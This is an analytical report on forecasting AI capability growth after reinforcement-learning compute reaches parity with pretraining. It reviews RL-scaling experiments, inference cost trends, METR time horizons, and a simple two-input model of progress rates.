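Larger pretrained models are one possible cause of a jump. Public scores for Anthropic's models can be read as a single step at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same pace of improvement before and after it. Wiblin attributed that step to the model's size. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public data allow this reading but argues that the unreleased models in METR's report rule it out, since they kept improving at the faster rate. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic has not released those models.

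The other is AI-assisted research. Suppose RL scaling had run its course, and the index would now rise by only 8 points a year. If AI help made that progress 1.8 times as fast, close to METR's estimate for Anthropic, the index would rise by

8 · 1.8 = 14.4 points a year

which is almost exactly the rate of the fast trend. On the chart, nothing would have changed. The same line would appear if RL were still delivering its full gains and AI help had added nothing.

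METR's finding that training compute did not grow faster does not resolve this, because it covers only total compute. A developer can shift a growing share of an ordinary budget to RL without changing how fast the total grows. The published estimates of how much of the gains came from AI assistance rest largely on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

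## How much each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute buys

Capability scores reflect both RL and everything else that developers changed in the same months. Researchers can isolate the effect of RL by training one base model with increasing amounts of it and testing the model along the way. Several groups have published such experiments on open models since late 2025. If RL compute grows fourfold a year, it gains only 0.6 of an order of magnitude annually, so the post-parity rate depends on how much each order of magnitude improves capability.

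### The largest public experiment

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. They also trained Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model. Every 100 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems that the researchers had held back. They then fitted a curve to the pass rate:

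R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C chip-hours of RL, and R₀ is the starting rate. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, M is the compute at which it is halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply it climbs. The curve is S-shaped on a logarithmic compute axis.

The curve predicted later training well. When fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of the longest run, it matched the measured pass rates out to 100,000. For Scout, a fit to the first 16,000 chip-hours stayed accurate to 45,000. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, did much worse. Fitted to the same part of the longest run, it implied that the model would eventually solve every problem, but the pass rate levelled off at about 65%.

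The fitted values for the long run (A = 64.5%, B = 1.70, M = 10,909) show how abruptly the returns end.

| Chip-hours of RL | Share of the total possible gain |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 46% |
| 50,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.95% |

The tenfold increase from 10,000 to 100,000 hours added about half of everything RL could add to this model. Another tenfold increase would add 2%. The table also shows that the test of the forecast was easier than it sounds, because the model had already made 93% of its gain by 50,000 hours. The prediction covered one doubling of compute on the flat part of the curve, so the test does not show that a short run can predict the steep part.

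Some choices changed the ceiling, while others mainly changed how quickly the model reached it. Starting from a basic recipe, the researchers raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% just by using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer. Replacing the loss function, the formula that turns graded attempts into updates, also raised it considerably. Most of the speedup came from better coordination between the chips that generate attempts and the chips that update the model, which left fewer of them idle. After the researchers combined the best choices, undoing any one of them barely changed the ceiling and mostly slowed training. Khatri and colleagues concluded on a conference slide that you "cannot fix a low-ceiling recipe by training for longer."

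Three further changes raised the ceiling of the combined recipe, which the researchers estimate to within about two points.

| Run | Ceiling | Chip-hours to reach half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, combined recipe | 61.0% | 2,542 |
| Same model, longer attempts | 64.5% | 11,272 |
| Same model, larger batches | 64.5% | 10,909 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.0% | 4,242 |

The base model made the largest difference. Scout outperformed the smaller model with a sixth as much RL compute. Developers who put part of their budget into better base models after parity therefore also raise what RL can achieve. An estimate that just adds the gains from pretraining and RL would miss this effect.

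### Larger models learn more per unit of compute

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, studied the effect of model size directly. They used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which share one design and range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and trained them by RL on about 50,000 mathematics problems. They tracked the failure rate L, the share of held-out problems that the model gets wrong, and found that it fell as a power of compute:

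log L = −k · log C + E

E depends on the model's starting level. The learning efficiency k is larger for models with more parameters N, but it levels off:

k = K / (1 + N₀/N)

One of their fits for the base models gives K = 0.135 and N₀ = 13.1 billion. A tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the failure rate by 10^−k, which gives the results below.

| Parameters | k | Fall in failures from ten times more RL |
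|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.005 | 1% |
| 7 billion | 0.047 | 10% |
| 32 billion | 0.096 | 20% |
| 72 billion | 0.114 | 23% |
| No limit on size | 0.135 | 27% |

Small models gain almost nothing from RL that works well on large ones. But most of the benefit of a larger model has been reached by 72 billion parameters. If the formula held at ten times that size, the fall would be 26% instead of 23%. The same experiment on Meta's Llama 3 models produced the same kind of curve, but it leveled off lower, at 16–19%.

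The levelling off appeared only when the researchers tested bigger models. In the 2025 version of the study by Tan, Geng and colleagues, the largest model had 14 billion parameters, and larger models performed better at every compute budget. The later version added models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and the 32-billion model beat the 72-billion one at small budgets because it could complete more training steps. Leading models in 2026 are probably far larger than any in either version, so applying the limit to them is a guess.

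If RL compute grew a thousandfold in a year, as it would at OpenAI's pace between o1 and o3, failures would fall by 55% at the 72-billion-parameter model's rate. If compute grew fourfold a year, failures would fall by 15% a year, and halving them would take more than four years.

### Straight lines and ceilings

Ord reads OpenAI's o1 chart as a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, so every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Under Tan and colleagues' power law, each tenfold increase removes the same fraction of the remaining failures, so it adds fewer points each time. Khatri and colleagues' S-curve has a ceiling, and further compute adds very little past the steep middle section.

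Each of the three models in the table starts at 50% and follows a different curve. The straight line gains 16 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, which is the slope of the o1 chart. The power law uses the 72-billion-parameter model's k, and the S-curve uses the long run's B and ceiling. The last column shows how long each tenfold increase would take if RL compute grew fourfold a year. Because the slopes come from different models and tests, the table compares the shapes of the curves and does not rank the models.

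| RL compute | Straight line | Power law in failures | S-curve | Time after parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 50% | 50% | 50% | |
| 10 times | 66% | 62% | 64% | 1.7 years |
| 100 times | 82% | 70% | 64.5% | 3.3 years |
| 1,000 times | 98% | 77% | 64.5% | 5 years |

After one tenfold increase in RL compute, which would take a developer nearly two years of post-parity growth, the three curve shapes give results within four points of one another. They separate clearly only after that. If the curve is a straight line, RL would keep adding a fifth as much each year as it did during the catch-up. If it is an S-curve and nothing else changes, RL's contribution would nearly stop, possibly before parity, and a developer on the flat part would gain little from more RL, however much it spent.

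In an appendix, Tan and colleagues found that an S-shaped curve also fit their results well. Their power law describes the steep middle of such a curve, where it is almost straight, but the slope of an S-curve falls to zero at both ends. Both curves fit the range that the experiments cover, but with more compute than that, the power law would mean continued gains and the S-curve would mean an eventual plateau.

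*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models RL as changing how often a language model picks each of the strategies it already has. If so, further training should change little once the language model reliably picks a strategy that works, which is one reason to expect a ceiling. The paper also shows that a straight line and an S-curve can each approximate this process locally, and that how well either predicts later training varies with the training data and the test.

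Their experiments only partly support the idea of a fixed stock of strategies. After RL on mathematics, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model used an average of 2.7 distinct approaches per question, down from 3.2. But 13% of its answers used an approach that did not appear in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. The base model might have found some of these with more attempts.

The researchers therefore also compared how many problems each model could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts. On mathematics, RL usually raised the success rate of a single attempt but lowered the share of problems solved within 1,024. On a planning task that the base model rarely solved, RL raised the single-attempt rate from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Whether the base model limits what RL can achieve seems to depend on how much the base model could already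 do.

Training on a fixed set of problems can also limit the gains from more RL compute. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips to study how best to divide RL compute in models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. With a larger budget, letting the model make more attempts at each problem helped, but only up to a point. In one comparison, 512 attempts remained the best choice even though they tried as many as 2,048. They argue that such a limit is expected when the base model and the problems stay the same, just as adding parameters without adding text eventually stops helping in pretraining.

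### Epoch AI's objection to the 10,000-fold estimate

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes Ord's estimate that it takes 10,000 times more RL compute to match 100 times more inference compute. Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts whose compute axes had no numbers, and outsiders do not know details that can affect those slopes. Epoch AI also argues that better algorithms can change them. In one of Khatri and colleagues' charts, the curve for their recipe is more than twice as steep as the curve for GRPO, the RL algorithm DeepSeek used for R1. OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL compute while it was a small part of the total cost, and Epoch AI thinks methods have probably improved a good deal since, largely through better and more varied tasks.

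The missing numbers are the weaker part of this criticism, since Ord later confirmed the range of the axes, but the small number of data points is a real problem. The slope matters so much because it is an exponent in the exchange rate. If RL's slope doubled while inference's stayed the same, RL would match inference almost one for one, and a 100-fold increase in RL compute would achieve what Ord says takes a 10,000-fold increase.

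Tan and colleagues' results lend Ord some support. Applying their 72-billion-parameter model's k to a model that starts at 33%, where o1's training chart begins, gives 60% after a hundredfold increase in RL compute, while OpenAI's chart shows 66%. The tests and models differ, so the match may be partly luck, but o1's slope does not look unusually low compared with that of an open model that received ordinary RL.

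Khatri and colleagues' results support Epoch AI's claim that the algorithm matters, but they do not show that steep returns last. The recipe with twice the slope is in the middle of an S-curve that later flattens. The paper's version of DeepSeek's recipe also became unstable after about 6,000 chip-hours, so part of the gap arose because that recipe could not use more compute. Switching to the better recipe gives a one-time gain, and doubling the slope again would take another discovery. Epoch AI notes that these runs used far less compute than o1 or o3.

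Most of the catch-up argument would hold even if the slope were twice as steep. At Ord's rates, RL's contribution falls from half a GPT-level step a year to a tenth of a step after the catch-up. If the slope had been twice as steep all along, the contribution would fall from one step a year to a fifth of a step. That is still a fivefold decline, and the absolute drop would be twice as large because RL would account for more of the earlier gains. Better algorithms prevent a slowdown only if they keep arriving after the catch-up. To fully offset the slower growth in compute, they would have to make the slope five times steeper.

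Ord explains the low slope partly by RL extracting less information than pretraining from each unit of compute, but a constant disadvantage would not lower the slope. Even if RL extracted 10,000 times less, the line would only shift to the right on a logarithmic axis. The slope falls only if RL becomes less efficient as training goes on, which can happen when attempts get longer. If the length of attempts grows in proportion to the number of updates, compute grows with the square of the number of updates, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many updates. That would halve the slope, which explains only part of the threefold gap Ord estimates between RL and pretraining. The early version of the Qwen2.5 study did find that larger models write longer answers as RL proceeds.

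A developer could avoid this by limiting the length of attempts. Khatri and colleagues did so by cutting the model off and telling it to answer. But when they raised the limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, training became slower and the ceiling rose, so a tighter limit saves compute but worsens the final result.

### More environments instead of more attempts

The experiments so far hold the training tasks fixed, so extra compute means more attempts at the same tasks. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested other ways to grow an RL run. It trained models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on tasks that require tools, including fixing software, using websites and operating apps, and separately varied the number of environments, tasks and attempts per task. An environment is the setting in which the model works, including the tools it can call and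 how they respond, and many tasks can share one.

For each quantity D they fitted

L = F · D^−α + L∞

where L is the negative logarithm of the success rate, L∞ is the part of it that more of D can't remove, and F is a constant. The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and code.

| What grows tenfold | α | Fall in the removable part of L |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 61% |
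| Tasks | 0.26 | 45% |
| Attempts per task | 0.11 | 22% |

Adding attempts had the smallest effect in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and task type. The runs that tested environments and tasks all used nearly the same amount of compute, so the gains in the first two rows came from variety alone. Of the three changes, only adding attempts used more compute, and that is the change most scaling experiments measure. Adding tasks also did little when there were few environments.

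Training environments help more when they differ substantially from one another. Adding a new code repository or app to the training set gave an exponent of 0.44, compared with 0.28 for changing the tools or grader within the same repository or app and 0.07 for changing only the content. Developers can therefore get much more from a given amount of RL compute by building or buying new environments, which fits Greenblatt's view that they were short of good ones in 2025.

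He and colleagues also worked out how to divide a larger budget. With ten times the compute, their recipe uses about 2.2 times as many environments, 1.9 times as many tasks, 1.3 times as many attempts and a model 1.8 times as large. This made training up to 1.7 times as efficient as the usual practice of adding attempts. If compute grows fourfold a year, a 1.7-fold increase takes less than five months, so better allocation would be a modest, one-time gain. New environments offer a larger, continuing return, but developers have to keep paying for them.

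### The distance to frontier scale

All of this evidence comes from runs far smaller than those at the frontier. Tan and colleagues' runs reached about 10²⁰ FLOP. If GPT-5's RL stage took between 2.5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, as estimates extrapolated from R1 suggest, it was 25,000 to 100,000 times larger. Khatri and colleagues' longest run came closer, using about 70% as many chip-hours as R1's RL stage, on faster chips. But the same estimates put GPT-5's RL stage at about a hundred times R1's. Nobody outside the leading developers has published a curve that covers the range where post-parity scaling will take place.

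The tasks are also narrow. Most of the experiments use mathematics problems with a single checkable answer, and Khatri and colleagues measured the pass rate on problems from the same collection they trained on. In Tan and colleagues' study, RL on mathematics improved scores on other mathematics tests, hardly changed scores on programming and science, and made the larger models worse at logic puzzles. An ECI-style average across many fields could therefore rise more slowly than any of these curves, unless developers also train on tasks from other fields.

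Holding the base model and environments fixed biases the experiments in the other direction. Khatri and colleagues' model trained on the same problems many times, and Tan and colleagues found that repeating a small set up to 25 times did no harm but repeating it 100 times caused overfitting. A developer at the frontier can add new tasks and start from a stronger base model whenever returns fall. Its progress would follow a series of S-curves, each with a higher ceiling, and could look like a straight line for years. The flat part of one curve is therefore weak evidence that RL as a whole will stall after parity. The pace of progress would depend more on how fast developers can produce better base models and new environments than on how fast RL compute grows. No published experiment has measured that pace at scale.

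## Growing inference spending per task as a second source of gains

After parity, a developer can still get better results by spending more on compute each time the model is used. This needs no new training run, and Ord expects developers to rely on it more as RL becomes expensive. But the cost recurs with every task, so spending per task can keep growing only while the compute costs less than the result is worth.

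### Longer thinking, more attempts and more agents

The simplest way to spend more on inference is to let the model write a longer chain of thought. This improves each model's performance only up to a certain length, which further RL can extend.

A model can also make several attempts at a task, after which a program or a person picks the best one. Epoch AI notes that Ord's estimates mostly leave this method out, so extra inference compute may bring more than he assumes. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

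1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model solves a task 20% of the time and its attempts are independent, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. However, attempts by the same model share its weaknesses. Suppose the model succeeds 40% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the other half. A single attempt still succeeds 20% of the time on average, but ten attempts solve only about 50% of the tasks, and even a thousand would not solve more than half. Extra attempts also help much less when there is no reliable way to identify the successful one, such as a test suite for code.

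Developers can also divide a task among many agents that work in parallel and check one another's results. Large jobs then finish sooner, but every agent makes its own requests to the model. According to Clubic's *L’IA coûte 725 fois moins cher*, the research firm Gartner expects the inference cost of a process run by agents to rise more than fivefold by 2028, even after efficiency gains.

### A human's wage as the yardstick

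For work that people also do, the cost of hiring a person roughly limits what the compute can cost. In Redwood Research's post on inference scaling, Greenblatt therefore suggests measuring an AI's cost as a fraction of the human cost of the same task. If an AI uses eight times as many tokens for an eight-hour task as for a one-hour task, the fraction is unchanged, and the developer could repeat that kind of progress indefinitely. If the AI does better on the same one-hour task only because it uses eight times as many tokens, the fraction rises eightfold, and such gains end when the fraction approaches one.

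Greenblatt expects a model's cost to rise roughly in proportion to task length up to some point, after which further gains take much more compute. For tasks with easily checked answers, he guesses that, over a wide range, eight times more compute doubles the time horizon. He suspected that most progress in 2025 came from models handling longer tasks at a similar fraction of human cost, though he thought much heavier spending had probably helped AI systems reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

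A reader of the post proposed comparing how fast the cost of a task doubles with how fast the time horizon doubles. If cost doubles faster, AI is becoming less competitive with people at the longest tasks it can do.

### What agents cost on METR's tasks

A few weeks before Greenblatt's post, Ord tried to estimate these costs in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* He defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of attempting a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the number of hours the task takes a person. METR could not simply give him the figures because it runs each model until performance stops improving, to be sure of finding the model's best, and sometimes spends many times more than that result required.

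Ord worked instead from a METR chart that plots time horizon against spending per task. He drew lines of constant hourly cost across it, found the cheapest line that each model's curve touched, and called the point of contact the model's sweet spot. Beyond it, each extra dollar buys less additional task length. The table compares his readings with the $120 an hour that the chart implies for a human software engineer. The last column shows how long spending could grow tenfold a year at constant prices before the agent cost as much as the engineer.

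| Model and task | Cost per human hour of work | Room below $120 | Time at tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, sweet spot | $0.40 | 300 times | 2.5 years |
| Grok 4, start of plateau | $13 | 9 times | 1 year |
| GPT-5, 45-minute tasks | $13 | 9 times | 1 year |
| o3, sweet spot | $40 | 3 times | 6 months |
| GPT-5, 2-hour tasks | $120 | None | None |
| o3, 1.5-hour tasks | $350 | Already above | None |

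Models with longer time horizons tended to cost more per hour, both at their sweet spots and near their plateaus. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising and that unsustainable spending was driving part of METR's trend. He compared the record time horizons to Formula 1, which shows what is possible rather than practical.

The evidence is weaker for the trend over time than for the costs of a single model. Ord had curves for only a few models and did not plot hourly cost against release date. METR estimated OpenAI's prices from those of o1, so the o3 and GPT-5 figures could be several times too high. In the discussion of the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt added that METR's curves show the results of cutting an agent off early, and that an agent set up to work within a small budget would probably do better. The steep rise in cost near a model's limit is still hard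 to dismiss, because it appears within single models and does not depend on comparing companies' prices.

METR (2026) later proposed a direct measure of the budget above which people become more cost-effective than an agent. At this budget, called the agent's expenditure horizon, a person and the agent would achieve the same improvement.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that a 1% speed-up takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. METR then had agents try to improve on the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds in six expensive runs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested the results. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains. An agent's expenditure horizon is the amount of spending at which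 it achieves as much as a person would for the same money. Across the models, the horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, which corresponds to a speed-up of a little over 1%.

Running an agent twice doesn't double the gain, even if the agent outperforms a person on a $1,000 budget. METR explains that an agent can find only some of the possible improvements, and once it has found those, a second run finds few more. METR expects this limit to disappear eventually, and agents that can find more kinds of improvement would keep gaining from extra spending for longer than these figures suggest. Cheaper tokens alone would help less here, because experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs.

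### Prices for old capabilities and for new ones

The cost of a task falls after a model first manages it. In a reply to Ord in February 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5–10 each year. It falls because companies train smaller models on the output of larger ones, teach models to reason in fewer words, and run them on better chips with more efficient software.

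On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of the problems in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, or about fivefold a year. At the fastest rate in Epoch AI's range, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

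Epoch AI also cautioned that models below a certain size may be unable to do general work as agents, however well companies train them. It added that small models that have learned from larger ones tend to be more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest.

A later study by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI found an even faster decline, 13-fold a year. They followed the cheapest model that could reach each score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, counting the tokens it used. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports that o3 cost about $0.30 a question to reach one level of performance on GPQA Diamond, and that GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same level less than 18 months later for $0.0004.

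Costs fall more slowly as a capability gets older. They fell by 66% a quarter (about 75-fold a year) when a model first reached a score, but by 32% a quarter (about fivefold a year) two years later. As Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* explains, the first seller of a new capability may be able to charge extra until competitors catch up. In that case, part of the early fall comes from a shrinking profit margin and does not free any chips.

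The best models have become more expensive to run. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined benchmark results with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It also found that a given score became 5–10 times cheaper each year. But running whichever model held the record became 3–18 times more expensive each year, because the record holders were larger and reasoned for longer. Both trends can hold at once. If compute becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times more of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

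How much of the progress came from higher spending depended on the benchmark. Among the models with the best score for their price, GPQA Diamond scores improved only about half as fast once Gundlach and colleagues held cost fixed, while progress on SWE-bench Verified and the mock AIME slowed by only 15–20%. The AIME slowdown seems small given Ord's finding that longer answers accounted for 92% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain on the same exam. But Ord compared one model with its presumed base, while Gundlach and colleagues followed many models over 19 months, during which long answers became much cheaper. They found that a model costing $0.10 to test matched what a $1 model had achieved about three months earlier. Longer answers can therefore raise scores sharply without staying expensive for long, at least on short, easily checked problems.

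Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, looked at list prices across the market and found a much slower decline. The price per token for a given level of capability fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, but did not fall in the last seven months of that period. Emberson and Roodman assume a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model, which few customers do.

Zhu also tried to estimate the price of a completed task, which would be the best single measure here. The August 2026 version of the study included an estimate, which Zhu withdrew in November. The token counts came from one measurement in mid-2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. One version of the index rose 0.31 a year on a log scale, another rose 0.79, and a third fell 0.48, but all three intervals included zero.

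| What the buyer pays for | Change per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A given score, average of five benchmarks | 13 times cheaper | Epoch AI |
| A given score on GPQA Diamond | 5 times cheaper (2.4 to 11.5) | Gundlach and colleagues |
| A given score on the mock AIME | 12 times cheaper (5 to 26) | Gundlach and colleagues |
| A given score on SWE-bench Verified | 5 times cheaper (0.7 to 32) | Gundlach and colleagues |
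| The record score at the time | 3 to 18 times dearer | Gundlach and colleagues |
| A token at a given capability, list price | 1.7 times cheaper (1.1 to 2.4) | Zhu |
| A completed task at a given capability | Unknown | Zhu |

The evidence is weakest for the long tasks that matter most to the argument about time horizons. SWE-bench Verified comes closest to ordinary software work, but its interval is wide enough to include no decline.

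### How long spending can keep growing

Suppose a task costs $1 in compute and $1,000 to have a person do. The gap is three orders of magnitude. If the AI uses ten times more compute on the task each year and compute stays at the same price, the gap closes in three years. If compute also gets cheaper, spending rises more slowly than the amount of compute. Let G be the ratio of human cost to compute cost, s the yearly growth factor in compute per task, and d the factor by which compute gets cheaper each year. The runway in years is

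T = log G / (log s − log d)

| Compute gets cheaper each year by | Spending grows by | Runway |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 times | 3 years |
| 1.4 times (better chips only) | 7 times | 3.5 years |
| 3 times | 3.3 times | 5.7 years |
| 5 times | 2 times | 10 years |
| 10 times | Nothing | No end |

The last two rows use the price declines for a fixed benchmark score, which are too generous for forecasting progress after parity. Prices fell partly because newer models are better trained and need fewer tokens, so a forecast that already includes better training would count it twice. Counting only better chips and cheaper serving suggests a runway of perhaps three and a half to six years for a task that starts a thousandfold below the human cost. Ord's figures show that many tasks start much closer to the human cost.

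Failed attempts further shorten the time before spending reaches its limit. Suppose the agent succeeds half the time and an engineer spends an hour, at $120, checking each attempt. The average cost of a success is then twice the sum of the compute and the checking, so to stay below $1,000, the compute for one attempt can't exceed $380. At tenfold annual growth and constant prices, spending reaches $380 about five months before it would reach $1,000.

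Longer tasks give inference spending more room to grow before it matches the cost of human labor. If time horizons double every seven months, the human cost of the longest tasks rises 3.3-fold a year, and spending that grows tenfold a year catches up in about six years instead of three. But this extra time depends on better models continuing to handle longer tasks, so it isn't a reason to expect that they will.

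A developer's chip supply also limits how much compute it can spend per task. Ord observed in 2025 that large AI companies were already starting to spend more compute on serving customers than on training. Suppose a company has 100 chips, uses half for customers and half for training, and owns 400 a year later. If customers send as many tasks as before but each takes ten times as much compute, serving them would require 500 chips, more than the company owns. If more efficient serving cut that to a third, it would require 167 and leave 233 for training. If usage also tripled, serving would require 500 again.

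For the whole industry, the limit on inference spending per task depends on how many agents people want to run. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the compute being built could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. If each agent used ten times more compute, the same chips would support a tenth as many.

Greenblatt guesses that each doubling of the time horizon takes eight times more compute. At that rate, using the whole runway, a thousandfold increase, would lengthen the horizon about tenfold. Spread over three years, that is a doubling every 11 months. Growing inference spending could supplement progress from training after parity, but it could not sustain a four-month doubling time by itself.

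### What a benchmark without a cost limit hides

METR intends its time horizons to measure the best a model can do, and it acknowledges that its method does not fully specify a budget. The unspecified budget matters little while agents stop improving at a cost far below a person's wage, but it matters more once they keep improving as the cost approaches that wage.

Suppose AI's time horizon at a fixed cost per task had been doubling every four months, or three times a year. After parity, this slows to 1.9 doublings a year, and testers start increasing their spending per task tenfold each year. Greenblatt guesses that the extra spending would add 1.1 doublings a year, so the published doubling time would stay at four months. For a customer with a fixed budget, it would lengthen to more than six months.

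Gundlach and colleagues found that by late 2025, GPQA Diamond scores had similarly levelled off among models below a given price, while the record kept rising. They cite an extreme case from another benchmark, ARC-AGI, where OpenAI spent about $3,000 per visual puzzle when it tested o3 at high effort.

Most capabilities that are too expensive at first become affordable as prices fall. If the delay is constant, customers see the same rate of progress, only later. The delay grows if the cost of each new record is further above what customers will pay. For example, if the cost of setting a record triples each year and the price of each capability then falls fivefold a year, the delay grows by about eight months every year. Affordable capability would then advance at only 60% of the pace of the records.

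### A second gain that happens once

Like growth in RL compute, growth in spending per task is a one-time gain. Developers began by spending far less on a task than the result was worth, so they could raise spending quickly. Once spending reaches the value of the result, it can't keep rising faster than that value, and the compute used on a task of a given size can grow only as fast as compute gets cheaper. At Ord's exchange rate, tenfold annual growth in inference compute adds a third of a GPT-level step a year. At the spending limit, compute that gets 1.4 to 3 times cheaper each year would add only 0.05 to 0.16 of a step a year.

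Unlike parity, this limit arrives at different times for different uses. A casual question is worth a few cents at most, while a company might pay thousands of dollars for a fix to critical software or a useful research result. Spending growth should therefore stop first in everyday use and continue longest in expensive, easily checked work, where several more years of growth are plausible. Spending could grow for longer on results that no person could produce, or could produce only much more slowly, because those results may be worth more than a worker's wage.

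## What rate of progress forecasts should assume after parity

Most forecasts of AI capability extend a trend line, so the forecaster has to pick a slope. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months up to 2024 and has doubled about every four months since. Both rates are doubtful guides to the years after parity, because one source of progress slows while others continue.

### Five assumptions and who holds them

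If the gains were a one-time catch-up, the doubling time returns to seven months, starting from a higher level than the old trend would have reached. Nesov called this plausible in 2025, as did the LessWrong post that put the one-time gain at about two years. Josh You worked out the compute arithmetic for this view in Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, but he predicted only that progress might slow. The doubling time would return fully to seven months only if pretraining and algorithms contributed as they did before 2024 and nothing new took RL's place.

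Other forecasters have used a rate between the old and the new, which makes sense if only part of the speed-up was temporary. In August 2025, Greenblatt extrapolated a doubling time of 170 days, or about five and a half months. At that rate, Redwood Research reported, AI was four years away from completing month-long tasks with 80% reliability.

Progress could also fall below its old rate. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that capabilities may level off soon unless developers find another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. Ord is less pessimistic but expects growing compute to give AI progress only about half the boost it has given since 2020.

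Anthropic extrapolates a doubling every four months, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project uses the same figure for the present rate. For that pace to last, some other input has to speed up as RL scaling slows. In early 2026, Greenblatt thought a large increase in training compute would make up for the slowdown for at least that year.

Finally, progress could accelerate further. Kwa and colleagues thought in 2025 that AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once the best models had time horizons of tens of hours, and that AI would then be able to do month-long tasks sooner. Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon of 16 hours or more is near that threshold. Kwa and colleagues also expected limits on compute to slow the trend somewhat, and extra investment in algorithms to make up part of the loss.

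### A model with two inputs

A simple formula shows what separates these cases. It is an illustration with round numbers, and nobody has fitted it to data:

progress per year = a · p + b · r

Here p is the yearly growth in pretraining compute, in orders of magnitude, and r is the same for RL compute. The gains from a tenfold increase in pretraining and RL compute are a and b, respectively. Ord estimates that a millionfold increase in RL compute helps about as much as a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute. A millionfold increase is six tenfold increases and a hundredfold increase is two, so 6b ≈ 2a, and b is about a third of a.

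Compute that grows fourfold a year gains 0.6 orders of magnitude, and compute that grows a thousandfold gains 3. Before RL, progress runs at 0.6a per year. During the catch-up, it runs at 0.6a + 3 · a/3 = 1.6a. After parity, both inputs grow fourfold a year, so the rate is 0.6a + 0.6 · a/3 = 0.8a. That is half the catch-up rate but a third faster than before RL.

The table varies b and adds a case in which pretraining compute stops growing at parity. All rates are multiples of a.

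| Gain from ten times more RL | Before RL | Catch-up | After parity | After parity, pretraining frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = a/6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| b = a/3 (Ord) | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| b = 2a/3 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| b = a | 0.6 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Doubling Ord's figure is a reasonable variation because Epoch AI considers his data on RL scaling thin. This change raises the rate after parity from 0.8a to 1.0a but also doubles the fall at parity.

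Freezing pretraining makes much more difference than any plausible value of b. On Ord's figures, it would cut progress to a third of its old rate. Progress would be somewhat faster than that in the first year, because RL would take all the new compute and grow sevenfold, but after that RL compute could grow only about as fast as total compute. To maintain the old rate, a tenfold increase in RL compute would have to produce as much progress as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

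Developers might freeze pretraining because they run out of text. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov estimated that a very sparse mixture-of-experts model, trained with the compute available in 2026, would ideally see about 400 trillion tokens. The largest datasets that developers had disclosed held 36 to 40 trillion. Text can be repeated up to about five times with little harm, so those datasets could supply up to 200 trillion. A 2028 model would ideally see 1,400 trillion, so even a dataset of 100 trillion tokens would have to be repeated 14 times. Less sparse models need less text, and developers could train on video, so the shortage is a reason to expect pretraining to become less productive, but it doesn't establish when pretraining would stop.

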